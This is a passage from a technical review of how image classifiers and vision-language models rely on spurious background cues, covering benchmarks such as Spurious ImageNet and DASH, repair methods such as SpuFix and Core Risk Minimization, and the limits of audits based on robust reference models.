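Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate the types of model. Zero-shot CLIP did comparatively well on unaltered photographs, both with and without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues tested CLIP models with ImageNet classification heads, and Wang and colleagues found that training such a head removes much of CLIP's advantage. A plausible explanation is that CLIP's image features don't strongly favour ImageNet's particular cues, but a head trained on ImageNet learns to use them.

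The noise test remains the exception. CLIP's mistakes on images without noise lower its relative core sensitivity, but they don't fully explain the result, because CLIP transformers also did badly on the ratio of accuracy drops. These models may use the whole scene more than others do, or background noise may disturb them more.

The spurious gap is more relevant than the noise test for judging how CLIP will handle an otter on land. Judging by this gap, zero-shot CLIP relies less on ImageNet's spurious cues than its accuracy would suggest, but it still uses them.

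### Vision-language models

Newer work has applied both tests to vision-language models. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models whether an object was in the picture, using three wordings of the question. On Spurious ImageNet, the correct answer is always "no". They also asked the same questions about 75 random ImageNet images per class, a baseline that the original benchmark lacks. This baseline shows how often a model reports the object when neither the object nor the cue is likely to be present.

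They also measured spurious gaps for the same 100 classes with their detector-based rankings, using 50 images on each side of the gap. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | "Yes" on Spurious ImageNet | "Yes" on random images | Spurious gap | Largest gap from 16 random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | – | – | 13.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
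| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 15.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 8.3 |

Spurious features made false reports five to eleven times as common, but the models still answered correctly for most of the photographs. We can't compare these rates directly with the AUC scores of classifiers, because a classifier has to choose one of 1,000 classes and can't answer "a feeder" or "none of these", while a vision-language model can say no.

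The gaps are inflated because Hosseini and colleagues tested up to 32 cues per class and kept the one with the largest gap. Choosing the largest of many noisy numbers gives a positive result even if no cue matters. To estimate this effect, they took the largest gap from 16 random rankings, shown in the last column. Chance could explain most of the gap for Qwen2-VL and about half of it for Llama-3.2 and LLaVA.

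The older neuron-based rankings don't have this problem, because there is only one per class. Hosseini and colleagues applied them to the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet and found gaps of 5.8 points for Qwen2-VL, 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.5 for LLaVA and 12.1 for Llama-3.2. A single random ranking would give a gap of about zero on average. Cues found with the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 therefore seem to affect vision-language models too, although 15 unusually difficult classes are a small and unrepresentative sample.

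Qwen3.5, from 2026, was not clearly better than the older Qwen2-VL. Its gap was larger on these 100 classes and on Hard ImageNet, but smaller on COCO's everyday scenes. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, since the method may find a strong cue for one model and miss an equally strong one for another.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches a much larger collection, ReLAION-5B, for misleading photographs. It covers 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. One version of the method starts from scenes that a language model suggests. Another uses a diffusion model to generate images in which the vision-language model reports the object but an object detector doesn't. Both then retrieve similar real photographs and keep the groups that consistently mislead the vision-language model.

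Some results were easy to explain, such as mountainsides that made the PaliGemma model report a ptarmigan, a bird that lives there. It was harder to explain why beads made the model report a leopard, and a person listing likely cues for leopards would be unlikely to think of them.

Augustin and colleagues turned some of these photographs into a benchmark called DASH-B. Two people checked that 1,341 of its images do not contain the object in question, and a similar number of images do contain it. GPT-4o-mini answered 86.3% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 75.1%, Ovis2-8B 71.4% and PaliGemma 2-3B 68.9%.

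On DASH-B's images without the object, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "yes" 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% on Spurious ImageNet. Much of this difference is probably due to how the images were selected. Every one of these DASH-B images had already fooled two other vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2, while the Spurious ImageNet photographs had fooled older classifiers. Neither rate estimates how often such errors occur in ordinary use. All these scores also come from small or older models, so they may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

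## Reducing reliance on a feature once it is found

Reducing a classifier's reliance on a suspected spurious feature also tests the diagnosis. If a classifier relies on feeders to recognise hummingbirds, weakening the feeder's influence should make it label fewer empty feeders "hummingbird" while still recognising most real hummingbirds.

A repair based on a wrong diagnosis should bring no such benefit. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a case of this with a text classifier for film reviews. Eight features had looked sufficient to sway the classifier but then failed a causal test, and the researchers applied eight debiasing methods to them anyway. Seven methods changed accuracy on film reviews by at most half a point, and accuracy on other kinds of text mostly stayed flat or fell. The eighth erased a whole part of the classifier's internal representation and cut accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. A large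 effect is therefore not enough to support a diagnosis. The effect has to be the predicted one, and the rest of the classifier's behaviour should stay intact. (These runs used one network and one random seed.)

Audits with robust models have led to three repair methods, which differ in how much of the classifier they change.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | Class scores at prediction time | Labelled neural PCA components and one pass over the training images of each affected class |
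| Low-spuriosity tuning | Weights of the classification head | Labelled neurons and 100 training images per class |
| Core Risk Minimization | The whole network | Core masks for the training images and a full training run |

### SpuFix: subtracting the feature from the score

Neuhaus and colleagues considered discarding or downweighting the training images that contain a spurious feature, but this would have required too much relabelling. Their method, SpuFix, instead uses the fact that a class score is a sum of contributions α from the neural PCA components. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever that contribution is positive:

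$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

S_k is the set of components labelled spurious for class k. The method keeps negative contributions because a strongly negative value can represent a different pattern.

In the made-up bird class from earlier, a feeder appears in 15% of the images and adds 2 to the score. The feeder's α is 1.7 in those images and −0.3 in the rest. SpuFix subtracts the 1.7 but leaves the −0.3, so an image with a feeder still scores 0.3 higher than the same image without one. This removes 85% of the feeder's effect. If the feeder appeared in 80% of the images, α would be 0.4 with a feeder and −1.6 without, and SpuFix would remove only 20% of the effect. SpuFix therefore works best on cues that appear in a minority of a class's images.

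SpuFix can lower a class score but never raise it, so it suits harmful features, which make the score too high when the object is absent. It does little for an image of an otter on land, where the "otter" score is too low, unless the wrongly predicted class also has a spurious feature whose contribution SpuFix can subtract.

### Finding the same feature in another classifier

The components belong to the robust model, so another classifier needs a matching direction. Neuhaus and colleagues run the training images of class k through both models. For each image x_s they take the second classifier's vector of weighted activations, ψ̃_k(x_s), subtract its class average, and multiply by the robust model's α for the same image. The sum of these vectors, scaled to length 1, is the matching direction:

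$$b_l = \frac{\sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)}{\Big\|\sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)\Big\|_2}$$

Of all directions of length 1, this one has the highest covariance with α. Two spurious components of the same class can have overlapping directions, and subtracting both in full would count the overlap twice. A least-squares fit avoids this by dividing the activations between them:

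$$P(x) = (B^T B)^{-1} B^T \big(\tilde\psi_k(x) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)$$

The columns of B are the directions b_l. SpuFix then subtracts the positive part of P_l(x) times the sum of the entries of b_l. The procedure recovers the original components exactly when applied to the robust model itself.

The formula gives a direction whether or not the second classifier uses the feature. It also captures anything that varies with the feature. If birds at feeders usually hover, for example, the direction may include hovering wings, and SpuFix would then subtract some evidence for the bird. *SwordBench* similarly reports, from experiments on removing concepts from CLIP's representations, that being able to detect a concept is not enough to remove its influence.

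### What SpuFix achieves

The table shows how the method affects ImageNet accuracy and the mean AUC for Spurious ImageNet, where a perfect AUC is 1. The last column shows how much of the gap to 1 the method closed.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
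| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 | 10% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-1k only | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |
| ViT-L CLIP | 88.2% | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 | 2% |

In the robust model, the AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. For "bookshop", whose spurious feature is a storefront, it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The robust model's accuracy also fell by 0.6 points, which Neuhaus and colleagues regard as partly a good sign. Some of the new errors are in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the image could often be classified correctly only from the surroundings.

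The improvement in the robust model is partly built in. The researchers collected the benchmark's photographs by looking for high values of α, and SpuFix subtracts α. They therefore also tried it on the 30 photographs that they had collected without using any model. The number labelled with the associated class fell from 21 to 7:

| Feature and class | Misled before | Misled after | Mean probability before | Mean probability after |
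|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder, "hummingbird" | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Canal buildings, "gondola" | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| US flag, "flagpole" | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

This is good evidence that the three components respond to these features in ordinary photographs and that the robust model relied on them. The small gains in the strongest models could mean either that those models rely less on the features or that the matching direction captures only part of what they use. Subtracting a core component of the same class would be a useful control, because the class score will drop somewhat whatever SpuFix removes.

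### Tuning the head on images without the cue

Wang and colleagues retrain only the classification head, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 classes that have a spurious feature. These 35,700 images make up less than 3% of the training set. Earlier work had suggested that a network's features already contain enough information to recognise unusual images, but that the head weights them badly. Each image passes through the full network only once, so tuning takes minutes on one graphics processor.

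They tuned five models, including ResNets and transformers, and stopped each run when the spurious gap fell below 5 points. The gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points, and validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The loss of accuracy is more informative than the final gap, which was set by the stopping rule.

Tuning on 100 random images from each of the same classes did not close the gap. The two runs differed only in which images they used, so the improvement did not come merely from extra training on these classes. This supports the idea that the rankings capture something the heads rely on. But the same neurons ranked both the training and the test images, so the improvement could partly come from camera angle or anything else that varies with the ranking. Running the tuned models on Spurious ImageNet would show whether they had also stopped labelling empty feeders "hummingbird".

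Part of the accuracy gap closed because the repaired models got worse at typical photographs. On high-spuriosity images, the heads tuned on low-spuriosity images were far less accurate than the randomly tuned heads. Overall accuracy fell, so these losses outweighed the gains. This tuning may still be worthwhile for a classifier that will often be used on photographs of otters on land, but a user can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether the model improved on those photographs.

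### Why tuning on errors fails

Several methods for reducing bias train further on the images that a model gets wrong, assuming that these images lack the usual cue. These methods would save the work of an audit if they worked. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by tuning heads on 100 misclassified images per class, adding random correct ones where a class had fewer than 100 errors. The gap closed slightly more than with random images but far less than with low-spuriosity images, and overall accuracy dropped substantially.

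Their explanation is that a missing cue is only one cause of errors. Wrong labels and images with several objects also cause them, and a head tuned on such images learns from unreliable examples. Low-spuriosity images, by contrast, can be clearer than average. Classes with negative gaps, such as "car wheel", may add to the problem, because tuning on their errors would focus on images that contain the spurious feature.

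Fatima and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 on Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a synthetic test that pastes objects at three sizes onto backgrounds with the original object erased. The hard images show small objects on random backgrounds. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a training set with few hard images, comparing plain fine-tuning with Just Train Twice (JTT), which repeats misclassified images, and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.

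| Training method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% | 43.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| JTT | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 66.0% |

JTT did worse than plain fine-tuning in every group. DFR, the closest of the three to low-spuriosity tuning, gained 2 points on the hard images and lost about as much on the easy ones. Fine-tuning the whole network on equal numbers of images from every group did better than either, averaging about 62% on the hard images with no loss on the easy ones. This suggests that the choice of images matters more than the reweighting scheme, and that retraining only the head may miss some of the possible improvement.

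### Core Risk Minimization

The third method trains a network from the start to rely on the object. Singla and colleagues add noise to everything outside the core mask c and ask the network to classify the image anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)} \big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the label and ℓ for the loss. If the mask covers the whole image, there is no noise and this becomes ordinary training. In practice, they draw the noise once per image and leave it out of randomly chosen batches, because networks trained only on noisy backgrounds got worse at clean images. They also tried a penalty on how strongly the loss depends on pixels outside the core, called saliency regularization:

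$$L_{\text{sal}} = \big\|(1-c) \odot \nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|^2$$

The table shows averages over four training runs of a ResNet-50, with the spread between runs for core accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy (noise outside the core) | Spurious accuracy (noise on the core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% ± 2.0 | 12.1% |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% ± 6.4 | 11.5% |
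| Saliency regularization | 75.1% | 54.4% ± 1.7 | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% ± 2.9 | 9.0% |

The combination raised core accuracy by 12 points with no loss on clean images. But the test uses the same kind of noise as the training, so a network could improve just by becoming more tolerant of noise. The fall in spurious accuracy is some evidence against this, since general tolerance should also raise accuracy when the noise is on the core.

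Both changes could also have another cause. During training, noise was always on the part of the image that didn't matter, so the network may have learned to ignore whatever is noisy. It would then do better with noise on the background and worse with noise on the object, but might still rely on clean water to recognise an otter. Saliency regularization avoids this problem because it can work on clean images, but alone it raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points. Measuring these networks' spurious gap on ordinary photographs would be a better test of their reliance on backgrounds than core accuracy.

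### Later repair methods

*NeuronTune* (2025) also retrains the last layer, but it intervenes on individual neurons instead of choosing images. Its tests include two ImageNet-based datasets. It reports that many repair methods raise accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy but lower the average, as low-spuriosity tuning does.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) planted artificial patterns in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images so that a network learned to use them as shortcuts. Fine-tuning barely reduced the network's reliance on the patterns. Editing the model, guided by a small set of cleaned images, brought its accuracy on images with the pattern close to its accuracy on clean ones. This result may not carry over to the features that audits find, because an artificial pattern is probably easier to separate from the object than water is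 from an otter.

The three audit-based methods are hard to rank because their evaluations used different measures (AUC, the spurious gap and core accuracy). Fatima and colleagues discuss SpuFix and the spuriosity rankings but did not test either. Scoring all three methods on both Spurious ImageNet and the spurious gap would be a simple way to compare them.

### When a spurious feature is worth keeping

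Singla and colleagues advise against removing spurious features everywhere without looking at each class. A flame, for example, is real evidence of a matchstick, even though it isn't part of one. In one photograph they show, most of the match lies outside the picture, and the robust model still identifies it from the flame. But the same model misclassified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. When they compared right and wrong predictions, they found 17 classes where spurious features seemed to help, though some of these may have wrong labels.

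Whether to keep a cue depends on where people will use the classifier. Suppose 60% of the photographs it receives of a flame in the dark show a match. "Matchstick" is then the best guess when nothing else is visible. If only 5% show a match and most show gas burners, the same guess is nearly always wrong. Neither the training set nor the label "spurious" is enough to decide whether to keep the cue. The label means only that the flame is not part of the match.

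Singla and colleagues wanted their method to train normally on images where the core features are absent. But they made the training masks from the activation maps of all the core neurons, even those an image activated only weakly. The maps are rescaled, so even an image in which the match is hidden gets a core mask, and noise can be added to the flame. Leaving out the noise for images that barely activate the core neurons would be closer to what they intended.

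## Whether one robust model can stand in for the model under audit

The audit finds features in one robust ResNet-50, but people usually want to check standard classifiers, so it assumes that these features also matter to networks trained in other ways. Neuhaus and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 57.9% for the robust reference model of Singla and Feizi and 81.2% for a standard ResNet-50. On at least 23% of the validation images, the standard network is therefore right and the reference model wrong. The standard network must use information in those images that the reference model lacks or underuses. Much of it is probably fine detail of the object, but some could be spurious cues that no robust neuron detects.

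The assumption can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a feature that the robust model uses but the model under audit hardly uses. A miss is a spurious feature that the model under audit uses but the list omits.

### The argument that data determine the features

Wang and colleagues argue that the features a model learns depend mostly on its training data. Whether a pattern predicts a class depends on the images, so nearly every model should learn the most predictive patterns, even if models differ in how much they use each one. Neuhaus and colleagues also attribute harmful features to groups of training images, such as hummingbirds at feeders, though they add that not every model will pick up every spurious correlation.

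The cross-model results partly support using one robust model to audit others. The spurious gaps of different models correlate across classes (at 0.69 on average, without a shuffled baseline), and the photographs in Spurious ImageNet mislead many standard networks. But both tests start from features that people found in a robust model, so they can only show whether other models use those features too. A standard network could rely on many other spurious cues without any change in its results on either test. The tests therefore provide evidence about false alarms but almost none about the spurious features that an audit would miss.

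The training method also matters more than the argument suggests. On Spurious ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a mean AUC of 0.851 and a ResNet-101 only 0.748, although both had trained only on the usual ImageNet images. This gap is larger than ViT-B's gain from pretraining on a much bigger dataset. How the researchers selected the photographs may explain some of it. Still, the evidence better fits a more cautious version of the argument, in which the data determine which cues are available, and the architecture and training determine how much a model uses them.

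### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training can change how much a model uses a cue. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses this in a linear model that predicts a number Y from several inputs. Y depends only on the core inputs, plus some noise. The spurious inputs are correlated with the core ones but add no information about Y once the core inputs are known, so an ideal predictor would give them zero weight.

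An attacker may now change the inputs by up to ε, measured in the ℓp norm. Moayeri and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error under the worst attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Here θ is the vector of weights, σ_θ² is the expected squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². Adversarial training thus adds a penalty on the size of the weights. That size is the ordinary length of θ for an ℓ2 attack, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights for an ℓ∞ attack, which caps the change to each input separately.

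A made-up example with one core and one spurious input shows the effect. Both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weight of the core input is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One predictor gives the core input the full weight of 1, and the other splits that weight equally between the two inputs. In the last row, the spurious input's values are three times as large, so a third of the weight has the same effect.

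| Attack | Scale of the spurious input | Loss, core input only | Loss, split between both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.6 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.6 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.6 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Without an attack, using the core input alone is better. Under the ℓ2 attack, splitting the weight between the core and spurious inputs reduces the weight vector's length from 1 to 0.71, and this benefit outweighs the loss of accuracy. The ℓ2 attack limits the combined change to all the inputs, so an attacker facing a predictor that uses more of them has to change each one less. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every input by the full amount, so splitting the weight helps only if the spurious input has a larger scale.

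This fits Tsipras and colleagues' example, where adversarial training removed only the weak inputs. The water around an otter is more like the large-scale spurious input in the last row.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their theorem. It treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph an object's shape can be core and its colour spurious. It also describes the loss that training aims to minimise, not what a network learns from a finite set of images. The theorem shows that the effect can happen, but only experiments can measure its size in a real network.

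### Experiments with twenty robust models

Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially robust models with standard versions. The robust models were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that others had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, at five strengths each.

One test used ImageNet-9, whose images show objects from nine broad classes pasted onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the fall in accuracy when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the standard baselines, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The strongest ℓ2 ResNet-50, with ε = 5, had a gap of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

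On Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new head on each frozen network and compared its accuracy on birds against their usual and opposite backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the standard model of the same size, as did six of the ten ℓ∞ models. In both tests the gaps grew almost steadily with ε.

They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of household objects in their homes. Robust models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than standard models did. On images with added blur or noise, which damages object and background alike, both kinds of model kept about the same share. A general weakness on unfamiliar images therefore doesn't explain the ObjectNet result. But ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint of the objects, so backgrounds may account for only part of the drop.

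The noise tests gave less clear results. Relative core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet-1M fell for ℓ2 models but not for ℓ∞ models, and this score also falls when a model makes more mistakes on clean images. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that an attacker can disturb cues more easily in a dataset with 1,000 classes than in one with ten. This is a conjecture, and their theory doesn't explain why some ℓ∞ models relied on backgrounds less than standard models did.

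In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images red for half the classes and green for the other half, with some exceptions, and trained ordinary ResNet-18s on them. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. The benefit was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. This supports the idea that a large spurious cue can help a network resist attacks, though a tint over the whole image is an artificial case.

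The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training and weak for ℓ∞ training. The usual reference model is an ℓ2 model with ε = 3, so it probably relies on backgrounds more than the networks it stands in for. A reference model trained with a smaller ε might be a better match. In the collection that Moayeri and colleagues used, the ℓ2 ResNet-50 is 70.4% accurate at ε = 1 and 62.8% at ε = 3. Earlier work found that gradients match visible structure best at intermediate robustness, so a model with a smaller ε may not be much harder to interpret.

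### False alarms

A reference model that overuses backgrounds will rank background neurons higher than a standard model would, which makes false alarms more likely. Wang and colleagues still see an advantage in this overuse, because any features the robust model overlooks may be core features, and the search is meant to find spurious ones.

This is a reasonable defence, because an auditor can check each flagged feature on the model under audit. In the noise tests, for example, a standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on the water neuron's region for drakes but hardly at all for American coots. Workers labelled the feature spurious for both birds, but for coots it is close to a false alarm on that network.

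The published results don't give an overall rate of false alarms. Spurious ImageNet covers only 100 of the 322 features that Neuhaus and colleagues kept, and it includes only photographs that fooled at least one standard network. It therefore leaves out features that mislead only the robust model. Researchers could estimate the rate by collecting photographs for a random sample of the 322 features, without using any classifier to choose the photographs.

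### Misses

The audit can miss a spurious pattern because the robust model doesn't detect it, the ranking places it too low, or the labellers call it core. Only the first is a problem with using a robust model. The ranking missed the hummingbird feeder, since the same robust model did use feeders.

Comparing two audits gives a rough idea of how often the neuron labels miss affected classes. The labels flag some spurious feature in 54 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. If they catch 54% of all affected classes, the 357 classes they flagged imply a total of about 660 (357 / 0.54). Wrong "spurious" labels would make this estimate too high. Classes with obvious cues are likely to appear in both audits, which would make it too low. The estimate also leaves out cues that robust models in general fail to detect, because both audits used robust models.

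Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single model can miss some dependencies. They argue that this happens only for patterns that other models respond to and the robust model doesn't, and that these are mainly adversarial patterns with no meaning for people, which an audit could safely ignore. This is plausible for tiny pixel changes, but it needs testing on a cue that people can see and that standard models are known to use.

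### The watermark on cartons

ImageNet has such a cue in the class "carton", where many training images have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory or a contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) overlaid half-transparent Chinese text on every validation image. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4% over all classes, but rose by 40 percentage points for cartons.

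Any text across the middle of an image can disturb a classifier, so the drop in overall accuracy doesn't measure reliance on the carton cue alone. Li and colleagues tried other texts on the same ResNet-50, which helps separate the two effects. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Overlaid text | Change over all classes | Change for "carton" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
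| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |

A 4-point change is only two of the 50 carton images. The 40-point rise is 20 images, and it occurs with the text that looks most like the watermarks in the training set. This is good evidence that the network treats that kind of lettering as a sign of cartons.

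All 32 models in the fullest comparison by Li and colleagues recognised more cartons when the watermark text was present. Models trained only on ImageNet-1k gained 22 to 44 points, and zero-shot CLIP models gained 12 to 16. Li and colleagues also found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, a collection used to train some of the CLIP models. The watermark fits the cautious version of the data argument well because every model learned the cue, but to different degrees.

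The cue also affects more than one class. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, pasted random strings of seven characters onto 998 ImageNet images and measured how well each output of 20 networks separated the altered images from the originals. The outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mostly on classes where text normally appears, such as "web site" and "book jacket". A sensitive output doesn't necessarily change the prediction, so GoogLeNet doesn't necessarily have 285 harmful features.

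### Whether the audit would find the watermark

The reference model can probably still detect this watermark despite its adversarial training. The overlaid text is 36 pixels high and nearly as wide as the image. If the strokes cover a tenth of that strip and the picture underneath is mid-grey, the text changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 12. Training with ε = 3 protects only against changes up to a quarter of that size, so a robust model could use the watermark too. None of the 32 models was adversarially trained, so this estimate still needs testing.

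Labelling is the more likely obstacle. Li and colleagues point out that the watermark lies on top of the carton, so its heatmap looks much like the carton's. They suggest this is one reason earlier work missed the cue. Crowd workers judged mainly by where the red area lay, and would probably have labelled such a neuron as core. The expert criteria of Neuhaus and colleagues would also fail, because they required heatmaps to lie mostly outside the object. An automatic comparison with the object's outline would have the same problem.

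The University of Maryland's Salient ImageNet website shows the 5,000 features, so an auditor can look up the five carton neurons and see whether any of them responds to lettering. Until that is checked, the watermark is only a possible miss. A "core" label wouldn't rule the watermark out, for the reason just given. A better test would apply the method of Bykov and colleagues to all 2,048 neurons of the reference model. If some neurons separated images with Chinese text from images without it, and had large weights for "carton", then the robust model would have detected the cue, and the ranking or the labels would have caused the miss.

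The spurious gap would not have revealed the mistake later. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, so sorting them by spuriosity can't separate those with it from those without it. The ResNet-50's accuracy on these images is only 48%, which is an indirect sign of the missing watermark. An auditor could look for this warning sign in other classes by checking whether a model does much worse on validation images than on training images.

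Whether or not the robust model detects the watermark, this example shows that an audit can miss a cue that people can clearly see. Wang and colleagues' reply covers only patterns that the robust model fails to detect, so it doesn't justify misses caused by the ranking or the labels.

### What a missed feature does after a repair

A spurious feature that researchers miss can become more harmful once they correct the model's reliance on the ones they found. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. Li and colleagues measured this with UrbanCars, a dataset of cars pasted onto urban or rural backgrounds next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

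They then gave several repair methods labels for the second object but not for the background. Deep Feature Reweighting, which resembles low-spuriosity tuning, reduced the accuracy drop caused by an unusual second object from 11.0 to 8.6 points but increased the drop caused by an unusual background from 15.4 to 19.1. Training a whole network on equal numbers of images from each labelled group increased the background drop to 60.2 points.

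The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. When Li and colleagues retrained a head with swapped backgrounds, the gain from the watermark for cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field has lacked a theory of when repairing one shortcut increases reliance on another. It would therefore be sensible to run the search again on the repaired model.

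### Searching the audited model directly

A robust reference model can't be the only tool for an audit, because its neurons don't change when the audited model does. Several other methods examine the audited model's own errors, heatmaps or neurons.

| Method | How it works | What it could add to robust neurons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering attribution maps | Groups images whose heatmaps for a class look alike | Cues with a typical position or shape, such as overlaid text | People must still interpret each group |
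| Error directions | Finds a direction in embedding space that separates a class's correct and incorrect images | Cues whose absence causes errors in this particular model | Needs enough errors |
| Captioned failure groups | Describes groups of misclassified images in words | A name for the cue | Captions may omit it |
| DiG-IN | Steers an image generator to activate a chosen neuron | Patterns that only the standard network's neurons detect | The generator has associations of its own |
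| Sparse autoencoders | Split a network's activations into a larger set of features | Cues that share a neuron with other patterns | Each feature still needs a label |
| SemanticLens | Represents each neuron by the embeddings of the images that activate it, so people can search neurons by text | A quick search of the whole network for a named cue | Limited to what the embedding model distinguishes |

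Clustering has the best claim to having found the watermark. Bykov and colleagues credit Anders and colleagues, who published a clustering method in 2022, with an early report of the watermark's link to cartons. Clustering can help because a band of text has a similar shape in many heatmaps, which is hard to notice in five photographs. But it has been used far less thoroughly than robust neurons have in audits. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, Anders and colleagues analysed only a few spurious features in a subset of 100 classes.

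The other methods would depend on details of the case. An error direction could reveal the watermark if it came from the training images, where only some cartons have the watermark, but not if it came from the validation images. SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., 2025) would let an auditor search for neurons that match "Chinese watermark", but the auditor would have to think of watermarks first. If its embeddings came from CLIP, they might also confuse the watermark with the carton, since CLIP models themselves use the watermark to recognise cartons.

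None of these methods can replace human judgement about what is spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that training data alone can't determine this in general, because two causal explanations can produce the same data but differ on which feature is reliable. Searching the audited model can reduce the number of spurious features missed, but someone still has to know, for example, that a factory's name is not part of a box.

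The robust neurons could also help show where a direct search is most needed. For each class, an auditor could fit a simple regression that predicts the audited model's class score from the 2,048 robust activations, then test it on held-out images. Images that score much higher than predicted contain something that the audited model uses and the robust neurons don't capture. Many of these images would probably show fine detail of the object, given the reference model's low accuracy. But if most of them shared a watermark or an odd background, the auditor would have found a possible spurious feature that the robust neurons missed, without searching the whole dataset.

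## What such an audit can and cannot establish about learned shortcuts

An audit can provide good evidence that a particular classifier has learned a particular shortcut for a class, meaning a spurious feature that it uses in place of the object. Showing that the classifier has learned no shortcuts is much harder, because the auditor has looked at only a few of the patterns it could be using.

| Result of the audit | What it supports |
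|---|---|
| People label a highly ranked neuron as spurious | The reference model uses the pattern for this class |
| The model under audit also gets worse when the pattern is missing | The model under audit relies on the pattern |
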